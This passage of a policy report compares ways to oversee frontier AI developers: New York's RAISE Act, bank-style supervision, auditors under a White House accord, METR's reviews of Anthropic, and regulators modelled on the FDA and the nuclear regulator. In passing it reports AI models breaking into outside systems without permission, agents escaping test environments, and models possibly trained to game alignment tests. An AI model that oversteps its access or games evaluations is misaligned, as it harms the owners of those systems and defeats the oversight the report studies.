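An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have made developers show their full safety plans to the state's homeland security and emergency division and hire an outside firm to audit them every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She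 approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state Senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*).

New York lawmakers replaced much of the original RAISE Act with California's wording, including its definition of the models covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). They must publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the reporting deadline, and AlgeriaTech News'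 *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

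The DFS office can also write detailed rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This may be its most important power, because officials could respond to a new problem without waiting for the legislature. The office can enforce some of the duties itself, and the state's attorney general can enforce others. But the law is mainly about disclosure, and a developer doesn't need the office's approval before releasing a model.

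The 72-hour deadline also helps only if the law requires the incident to be reported. New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's, and Californian officials said that July's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet their reporting threshold. If New York's definition works the same way, OpenAI would not have had to tell DFS about the break-in at all. The office might be able to clarify the definition through its rules, though an agency can't normally rewrite a statute.

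Hochul's complaint about vagueness explains why she wanted amendments, but not why New York chose its financial regulator. AlgeriaTech News cites the department's reputation for aggressive enforcement, its cybersecurity rules and its experience auditing the companies it regulates. These reasons are sensible, but they come from the outlet, not the state. The department has spent years making banks report cyberattacks, so it should at least know what a useful report looks like.

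Hochul signed the original RAISE Act about a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, so the federal government can threaten the act in the same ways it can threaten California's law. The legislature left room for compromise on reporting by letting the DFS office accept federal rules in place of the state's own.

### Would independence help?

Governments can be tempted to stimulate the economy too much or to let inflation reduce their debts. For decades, the usual argument for independent central banks has been that they remove this temptation (OMFIF, *Governor Andrew Bailey’s rethink of central bank independence needs one more step*, 2026).

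A president might be similarly tempted to approve a dangerous AI model to stay ahead of China, or to delay a model because its maker had criticised him. After the June export restrictions, people who disagreed about the jailbreak could also disagree about whether officials had acted out of personal dislike. The order would have been easier to trust if it had come from someone the president couldn't dismiss.

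But many financial authorities don't have that kind of independence. The US Treasury already helps run the government's review of frontier models, and the Treasury secretary sits in the president's cabinet. The governor of New York appoints the superintendent who runs the state's Department of Financial Services. Choosing a financial authority for its independence therefore mostly means choosing a central bank.

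Central banks can defend their independence partly because the public can check the inflation rate every month and see whether the bank has met its main goal. In his speech *Central bank independence* (2026), Bailey said the concept was incomplete and therefore more challenged. Financial stability, a central bank's other big job, has no such monthly figure.

The safety of AI models would be even harder to measure. If a regulator delays five models and no disaster follows, the delays may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. A legislature needs to supervise an official with such a vague goal more closely than one with an inflation target, which would make the official less independent. A legislature can also give the head of any agency a fixed term and a protected budget, so it can get most of the benefit of independence without using a central bank.

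### Conflicts with the central bank's other work

Overseeing AI models could also put a central bank's existing independence at risk. Suppose the Fed blocked a model that the president wanted released. The president couldn't easily overrule the Fed, but could choose its next chair partly for their views on AI, and that chair would also help set interest rates.

Central banks have some practice in keeping different jobs apart. The Bank of England has one committee for interest rates and another for financial stability, and it could add one for AI. But the governor, Andrew Bailey, sits on both of those committees and would presumably have to defend the AI decisions too. A separate agency would do much more to protect monetary policy from disputes over AI.

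The central bank's duties could also conflict. Dina reports that companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early September, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Bailey told the BBC that markets were pricing every AI company as a winner and that asset prices could fall at some point. If a central bank discovered that a leading developer's new model was dangerous, withdrawing it might trigger that fall. Officials responsible for both financial stability and model safety would have a reason to delay the withdrawal until markets were calmer.

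Bank supervisors face this dilemma too, because closing a weak bank can frighten the customers of healthy ones, and they don't always handle it well. A separate AI regulator would also worry about a market crash, but preventing one wouldn't be its job. It could warn the central bank in advance, so that each could do its own work.

Other dangers have little to do with finance. In *The institutional form of independent central banks*, a speech in September 2026, Bailey said that central banks exist to protect stable money and a resilient financial system. Parliament could add protection against biological weapons and runaway agents to those purposes. But the governor would then have to divide attention between a bank failure this week and a pandemic that might never happen, and would probably put the bank failure first.

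Supporters of a role for central banks can fairly reply that cyberattacks threaten finance. Bailey wrote in his essay that central banks "cannot stand aside", and he is right that a large attack could stop payments. This is a strong argument for having central banks advise the people who test models. A central bank knows which systems would do the most damage if they failed, and testers could use that knowledge to choose which systems a model should try to attack.

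### Skills, secrets and money

Financial supervisors often lack the necessary skills. S&P Global finds that most are at an early stage in using AI for their own work, and that slow progress could limit their ability to judge the models their banks use. In the Cambridge survey, fewer than a quarter of financial authorities even collected data on how the industry was adopting AI. Judging whether a frontier model could design a pathogen is much harder than judging the models banks use.

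Central banks and financial regulators could hire specialists, as Britain's AI Security Institute did. But in Britain those specialists would probably come from the same small group of people the institute wants to hire, so moving the job to the Bank of England might only divide them between the bank and the institute. In a country with no such institute, a well-funded central bank might be a reasonable place to start one.

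A better argument for financial supervisors is their experience with secrets. A rumour that a bank is in trouble can make customers withdraw their money and so make the rumour come true, so supervisors are practised at keeping information confidential. They also know how to question reluctant managers. But model weights and lists of unpatched flaws need stronger protection than most banking documents, and foreign spies might try hard to steal them. The recent intrusion at the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network raises doubts about whether financial authorities could keep them safe.

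Financial regulators commonly fund their supervision by charging fees to the companies they supervise, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay says that in 2014 the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. It counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so similar teams for all of them would need between 45 and 120 people. Even if each person cost $500,000 a year, 120 people would cost $60 million a year, or $10 million for each of six developers. A company with annual revenues above $500 million could afford that.

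The main obstacle would be public pay rules, and a law could exempt any agency from them. Fees also have a disadvantage, because a regulator that gets all its money from six companies might hesitate to do something that would drive one of them abroad.

### Have bank supervisors earned it?

Bank supervisors' record is mixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they looked closely at individual banks but largely missed the risks from connections between them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in a depositor run in March 2023, the Fed's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

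The second failure is more worrying for AI. The supervisors had the documents and the legal powers, and the bank's problem, losses on bonds when interest rates rose, was well understood. An AI supervisor would have to act on much less certain evidence, against companies with more technical knowledge than its staff.

British financial authorities have also faced criticism over AI in particular. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee said the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the FCA exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly. The two authorities agreed in April to take steps in response.

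Bank supervisors arguably have an advantage because they have already learned from their failures, while a new agency would still have to make mistakes and learn from them. After 2008, supervisors developed stress tests and began to compare many banks on the same issue. But a new agency can adopt those reforms from the start without taking on responsibility for banks, so direct supervision by a central bank looks like the weakest of the three proposals. A regulator such as DFS avoids the threat to monetary policy, but it still has to acquire the skills and look beyond finance.

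### Supervision without the bank

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills makes the best-known argument for copying the method of bank supervision. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information and the discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read documents, question staff and examine new products before they go on sale.

For AI, Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would report regularly on its safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and learn about models that staff were using before the public knew of them. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious danger, they could delay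 a release, demand changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

They could also decide the order in which people got a new model, so that critical institutions had time to prepare. Anthropic did this on its own initiative with Project Glasswing. Under Wills's scheme, a public official could have required it and added the hospital or the European bank that Anthropic had left out.

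Supervision is attractive because officials don't need to know in advance which danger will matter most. A legislature that wrote detailed rules in 2024 might have covered chatbots at length but left out agents that break out of a test environment. A supervisor could have started asking about those agents as soon as developers began to build them. The drawback is that a company may not know what it has to do until a supervisor tells it. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, acknowledges that supervisors have real power, at times with limited accountability, but argues that they often use it effectively.

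Some methods of bank supervision have already spread beyond finance. A British speech published by the BIS calls bank supervision unusually interventionist for a capitalist economy, but notes that Britain's energy and water regulators have started to adopt parts of it. They did this without the Bank of England taking over their work.

### Resident examiners

Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the Fed's teams spend most of their time reading them. The teams also meet regularly with bank managers. The LessWrong essay quotes a typical question from such a meeting: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

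Somebody could have asked this at Anthropic in February, when staff began to use Mythos Preview widely after a 24-hour review. An examiner assigned to the company could have read its results, and might have told the cyber agencies about the model weeks before the public heard of it.

Examiners don't always have to work inside the company. The American OCC stations staff at some banks, while British supervisors tend not to. According to the essay, AI supervisors could probably do most of their work remotely too. When they need to study a model's inner workings, they should do so at the developer's offices, so that there is no second copy of the weights to steal.

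Bank supervisors usually check how well a bank manages its risks and leave decisions about individual risks to the bank. They look more deeply only when something seems wrong or especially important. This works partly because banking has agreed measures of risk, such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a bank could lose over a given period in all but the worst cases. AI has no such measure, so an examiner might find a company's paperwork and committee meetings in order and still miss a dangerous model because the company had run the wrong tests. An AI supervisor would therefore need its own testers as well as examiners who can review a company's records.

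### Stress tests and systemic designation

In a bank stress test, supervisors invent a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital at the end. An AI supervisor could similarly test every frontier developer against the same emergency. For example, someone might publish a complete jailbreak on a Friday evening, just after an agent in a test environment has reached the internet. The supervisor could assess how soon each company would notice, who could shut the agent down, and whether that person could be reached.

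Supervisors could run part of this exercise in the company's real systems, by planting a simulated alert that model weights had been stolen and timing the response. They could then compare companies and tell the slowest to copy the fastest. But there would be no clear pass mark, as there is for a bank's capital ratio, and a good response to a model's escape wouldn't show that the model was safe to sell.

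Regulators give the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the financial system a special status, with stricter rules and closer supervision. American law also lets a council of financial regulators place some non-banks under the Fed's supervision, but only if they are predominantly engaged in finance, which generally means that at least 85% of their revenue or assets are financial. OpenAI is far below that threshold, so Congress would have to change the law before the Fed could supervise it in this way.

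Reserving the heaviest supervision for a few companies, as bank regulators do, would also suit AI because dedicated teams are expensive, but the criteria for choosing those companies would have to be different. Bank regulators look at a bank's size and links to other institutions, but a small AI developer with few customers could still produce a very dangerous model. An AI supervisor would have to look at what a company's models can do and how much it spends on building them.

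### Wind-down plans and capital

Large banks have to write plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could close without a public bailout or a wider panic. AI developers need similar plans, because even a leading company can fail. Bailey told the BBC that Netscape led the early internet and then disappeared. If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its creditors might want to sell the model weights to the highest bidder, and the security staff who protected the weights might already have left.

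A wind-down plan could name who would guard or destroy the weights, how the company would stop agents that were still running, and how much time customers would get to switch to an alternative. It would also help if the company stayed in business but had to withdraw a model. In June, Anthropic's customers had only hours to switch. With a plan on file, officials could have already known which hospitals or utilities depended on Fable 5, and given them a little longer if the danger allowed it.

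Capital rules are the hardest part of bank regulation to apply to AI. A bank's capital absorbs the bank's own losses, which supervisors can estimate from long records of bad loans. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other than its developer. Nobody has comparable data on engineered pandemics, so any capital requirement would be close to a guess, and no developer could hold enough money to cover the damage from such a pandemic.

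A smaller version might still be worth having. A law could require developers to hold insurance or set money aside for more ordinary damage, such as the cost of repairing another company's systems after an AI agent breaks into them. That would give developers a financial reason to be careful and would compensate some victims. But it could keep out small newcomers, as bank capital rules sometimes do, and it wouldn't recall model weights that had already been published.

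### Keeping supervisors at a distance

Examiners who closely supervise one company for years may come to see things as its managers do, or hope for a job there. Simple reporting rules mostly avoid this problem. Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to notice. A supervisor can also make unreasonable demands in private, and the company may give in because it fears something worse.

Bank regulators have tried several remedies, which Wills lists and the LessWrong essay recommends for AI. They move examiners to a different company at least every five years, examine one issue across many companies at once, and have other organisations review the supervisors' work. Comparing companies should work particularly well for AI, because there are few frontier developers. If five developers keep records of their agents' actions and the sixth doesn't, the sixth company's examiners would have to explain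 why they accepted that.

Other items on Wills's list will need changes. Five years is a very long time in AI, so examiners might have to rotate every year or two, before they had learned much about the company. The list also includes a ban of several years on joining a company one has supervised. A bank examiner's knowledge would still be useful afterward, but an AI researcher's might be out of date, and there are only a handful of other employers at the frontier. A strict ban could deter the people an AI supervisor most needs. A one-year ban with full pay might be enough to make a job offer less tempting during an examination.

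## Company controls, outside auditors and industry self-regulation

Examiners can work outside the government. Every company listed on an American stock exchange pays private accountants to check its books. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls in a similar way.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new name for AI). The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either, so the accord does not cover many of the best downloadable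 models.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies signing the accord should set up. First, staff monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside firm audits whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company acts on them.

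The wording about break-ins came after several real break-ins. By then, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. A signatory would break no law by never hiring an auditor, but it might if it falsely told its investors that it had been audited. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026).

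### Deadlines and the task force

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the government. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
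| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, they also arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check against. A company could ask its new auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work. The committee may well hold its first meeting before it has an audit to read. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold that meeting.

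The companies agreed these dates with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle fast-moving AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

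The 120 days, counted from 15 October, end on 12 February 2027, so the task force has less than two weeks after the January deadlines to see whether the companies kept their promises.

### How an audit works

Suppose a developer's standard requires staff to record everything an AI agent does during a test, and to disconnect the agent within ten minutes if it reaches the internet. An auditor asks for a list of last year's tests, picks 200 at random, and finds that 14 have no record. The auditor then simulates an escape on a Saturday night, and staff take 50 minutes to disconnect the agent.

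The auditor reports that the control failed. Managers can dispute the finding, perhaps by arguing that Saturday was unusual. The board committee reads both sides and tells the company to hire night staff. A month later, the auditor stages another escape to see whether the change worked.

The accord covers parts of this process and leaves the rest to each company:

| Step | What the accord provides | What it leaves open |
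|---|---|---|
| Standard | Companies adopt minimum internal standards | How strict they must be |
| Access | An outsider assesses the controls | Which models, records and staff the outsider may see |
| Testing | The same assessment | Who is qualified, which methods they use and how often |
| Report | The board committee receives it | Whether anybody outside the company does |
| Failure | The committee makes sure the company fixes the problem | How fast, and whether a release has to wait |

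The standard matters most, because the developer in the example would have passed the Saturday test if it had allowed itself an hour to disconnect an agent. The public also cannot compare these standards with the government's own testing framework, because the White House has not published it.

Even a well-meaning company would find it hard to write a good standard. Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, wrote four days before the signing that talk of auditing was "putting the cart before the horse". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. For now, then, an audit can show that a company follows its own rules, but not that following them is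 enough.

Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A board committee that reads an alarming report a week before a big launch therefore has obvious reasons to call the problem fixable, and it would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

### Who checks the auditors?

The accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what makes that person independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A developer might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the biggest risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a small part of the system for an endorsement of the whole.

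Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and so would benefit if companies had to hire accredited assessors. She is still right about the text. Her proposed remedies are fairly ordinary: minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and a second firm to review the first one's work. She also recommends accreditation, the remedy that would help Schellman most, but only "where appropriate".

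None of the signatories seems to have answered Desai directly. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had set out its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, and they shouldn't own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a business helping companies adopt Anthropic's models, under a partnership the two announced in December 2025. At present Anthropic decides whether that counts as dependence, which is the kind of question an outside rule would settle.

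The big accounting firms are interested too. EY published advice for boards in November (Duggan, 2026, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*). Publishing advice is fine, but a firm that advises a developer on its controls shouldn't later audit those controls.

Cotra would instead deal with bad auditors by making them publish their evidence. If evaluators explain what they saw and how they analysed it, other scientists can tell which ones are competent, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one. This requires the company's permission to publish, but no licensing body or agreed standard.

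### METR at Anthropic

METR is probably the best test of how much an outsider can achieve without legal powers. It is a nonprofit funded by donations, and it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from the staff of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it examines.

METR has also been willing to criticise them. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the full and redacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out. In May 2026 it examined a later Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Among other things, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Anthropic then gave METR more access, which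 suggests that one harsh review need not end the relationship. Also in May 2026, METR finished a pilot with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, in which it examined their models and confidential information and prepared a private report for each, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

METR's biggest review so far, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Officials would want to know this because a model that helps to build its successor could bring dangerous abilities sooner than they expect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. The reviewers held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw test scores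 for models that Anthropic had never released, but neither asked for nor received access to those models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, a score that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times, while other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

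A smaller finding better shows the value of outside review. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic called it "plausible" that the pace had more than doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. No journalist or official could have noticed the difference between the two versions without access to the private one.

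METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept control of its conclusions, could say where a redaction mattered, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

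Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it decided what to redact. Giving a public body the right to read the full version would solve much of this problem without publishing anything. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

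In mid-October, while METR was working on this assessment, Anthropic announced that it had brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

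METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, but it still depends on Anthropic's cooperation, because the company could refuse individual requests or end the arrangement. It would also be hard to extend this arrangement to the whole industry. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, on one question at one company. Charities are unlikely to fund that much work on every important question at every developer, every few months. If they don't, the money has to come from taxpayers or the companies.

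### When the client pays

Accountants have faced this problem for almost a century. In 1933, when Congress was deciding whether to require audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, an accountant named Arthur Carter urged senators to leave the auditing to his profession. When Senator Alben Barkley asked him, "Who audits you?", Carter answered, "Our conscience."

Congress accepted the private auditors, and for decades they largely supervised themselves. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts, and Andersen collapsed the next year.

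Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Since then, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, has hired a listed company's auditor. The auditor may not sell that client most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge has to change every five years. The act also created a public board that inspects auditors and can fine them or ban them from the work. Listed companies and brokers pay for the board through a compulsory fee, so an accounting firm can't reduce its inspectors' budget.

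These reforms helped, but the client still pays the auditor. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose some audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing in 2020.

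The White House accord takes the independent committee from this system but has no equivalent of the public inspectors. AI auditors will also lack a check that accountants have. False accounts tend to come out eventually because the company runs out of cash, but a developer with weak controls might go years without a disaster, and during that time a lenient auditor would look as good as a strict one.

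The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned rather than chosen by the plant, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants polluted less.

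Measuring smoke is far easier than judging a frontier model, and repeating the measurements would be the hardest part to copy. But assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would be simple for six companies. The accord instead lets each company choose and pay its own auditor.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private examiners much more power. In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), they worry that governments lack the skill and speed to regulate AI in detail. The government would instead set a required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon, and license private firms that can show they know how to achieve that outcome. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these firms.

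The private regulator would write the detailed rules, design the tests and inspect the developer. Officials would oversee the regulators and could take away the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the target. A regulator that found a cheaper way to test for the same danger could win customers from its rivals, so safety testing would attract investment. Private regulators could also pay their staff as much as the developers do, which few public agencies can.

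The licence would fill several of the gaps in the accord. A developer couldn't hire an unqualified friend, and officials could demand to see reports. (The draft bill on frontier AI that Anthropic circulated in Congress this autumn would not require evaluators to have a licence.)

But the developer would still choose and pay its regulator, and competition between private regulators could make that worse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade bundles of mortgages, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. The agencies gave top marks to many bundles that later failed, although American regulators had officially recognised them as rating agencies. In AI there might be only six big customers, so losing one could cost a private regulator a large part of its income.

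Hadfield and Clark's remedy is the government's threat to withdraw a regulator's licence, which works where officials can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, for example, they could count crashes and soon see which regulators' clients had too many. They can't do this for engineered pandemics, so they would have to judge each regulator's methods, which would take much of the technical skill the scheme was supposed to save them from hiring.

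A government could still license private regulators but stop letting developers choose among them. It would instead assign each developer a regulator for two years and pay that regulator from a common fund, as in Gujarat. Private regulators would then compete to impress the officials who assign them. The scheme would lose some of its appeal as a market, but a developer could no longer dismiss a regulator for being strict.

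### An industry body like FINRA

Nearly every American brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so firms can't choose their examiner. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation funded by the industry. It writes rules of conduct for its more than 3,000 member firms, examines them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

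Brokers pay for FINRA, but no broker can take its fees to a more lenient competitor, which deals with part of the payment problem. There is still a risk that the industry as a whole will want weak rules. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, and the SEC can impose changes to FINRA's rules.

The accord commits the AI companies to meet regularly and agree on standards, which is a small step in this direction. An industry body with its own examiners could do more. If one developer's agents escaped from a test, the examiners could look for the same weakness at the other five developers the following week. Cotra points out that competitors find it very hard to share such details privately, for social and legal reasons, so a common examiner could be especially useful.

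The industry could capture a self-regulatory body more easily in AI, because the body would have so few members. No single firm matters much to an organisation with 3,000 members. In one with six, each firm might pay a sixth of the budget and supply many of the people who know enough to write the rules. The six could also agree on standards that they already meet but that a newcomer could not afford to meet.

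An industry body can also miss misconduct that falls outside its authority. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years but had no authority to inspect the investment advisory side of the same firm, where he ran one of the largest frauds in history. The SEC had that authority and received several warnings, but it also missed the fraud. An AI industry body whose rules covered only released models would have a similar blind spot for what companies do with models internally.

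A private body also could not easily make the final decision to stop a model. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. An AI industry body that ordered a developer to withdraw its main product would face the same objection. It would need a public agency to approve its rules and hear appeals, and no such agency exists for AI.

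## Proposals for a new national AI regulator

Congress could create a dedicated AI regulator, a public body whose main job would be to oversee developers directly. It would have its own staff, budget and legal powers.

The designers of a new national AI regulator would have to choose between licensing and supervision, or combine them as bank regulators do. They would also have to decide who runs it. A minister can act quickly but usually depends on the president or prime minister for the job. An independent commission has several members with fixed terms, which makes it slower but harder to pressure. The protection of a fixed term now looks weak in the United States. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, four years before his term was due to end.

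A cheaper design is a technical centre that tests models and passes the results to existing regulators. It could warn the aviation regulator, for example, that a model is good at breaking into airport systems. But the aviation regulator has no authority over the model's developer, so somebody else would still need the power to stop the model.

### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. This burden of proof would suit AI, because the developer knows most about its model and can afford the tests. Clinical trials are harder to copy, because they measure what happens to patients who take a drug as directed, but the worst harm from a model might come from deliberate misuse.

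The FDA has struggled with misuse too. In 1995 it approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label suggesting that the drug's slow release would discourage abuse. The manufacturer had no clinical study to support this, and people soon learned to crush the pills. The official who oversaw the review later worked for the manufacturer.

Nuclear regulators give permission in stages. An American company has traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then keeps inspectors at the plant. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a large training run, before staff use the model widely, and before release. But the first AI permit would rest on very little evidence, because a developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas engineers can calculate a good deal about a reactor before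 anyone builds it.

Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel to hold in the high-pressure water. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February 2002. Its inspector general later found that the commission had done so largely to spare the owner expense.

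The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks. An AI regulator short of experts might also let a developer's engineers run routine tests and run the unusual ones itself. In aviation, though, those employees check designs against detailed standards based on decades of flights and crashes. AI has no such standards, so a developer's staff would have much more room to resolve doubts in their employer's favor.

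Delegation can fail even with good standards. Boeing admitted that two employees had deceived the FAA about software in the 737 MAX that could automatically push the plane's nose down. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The nuclear model is probably the most useful of the three, because only it would put officials inside a company before the company has a product to sell. The main bill in Congress would not do this.

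### The FRONTIER Act

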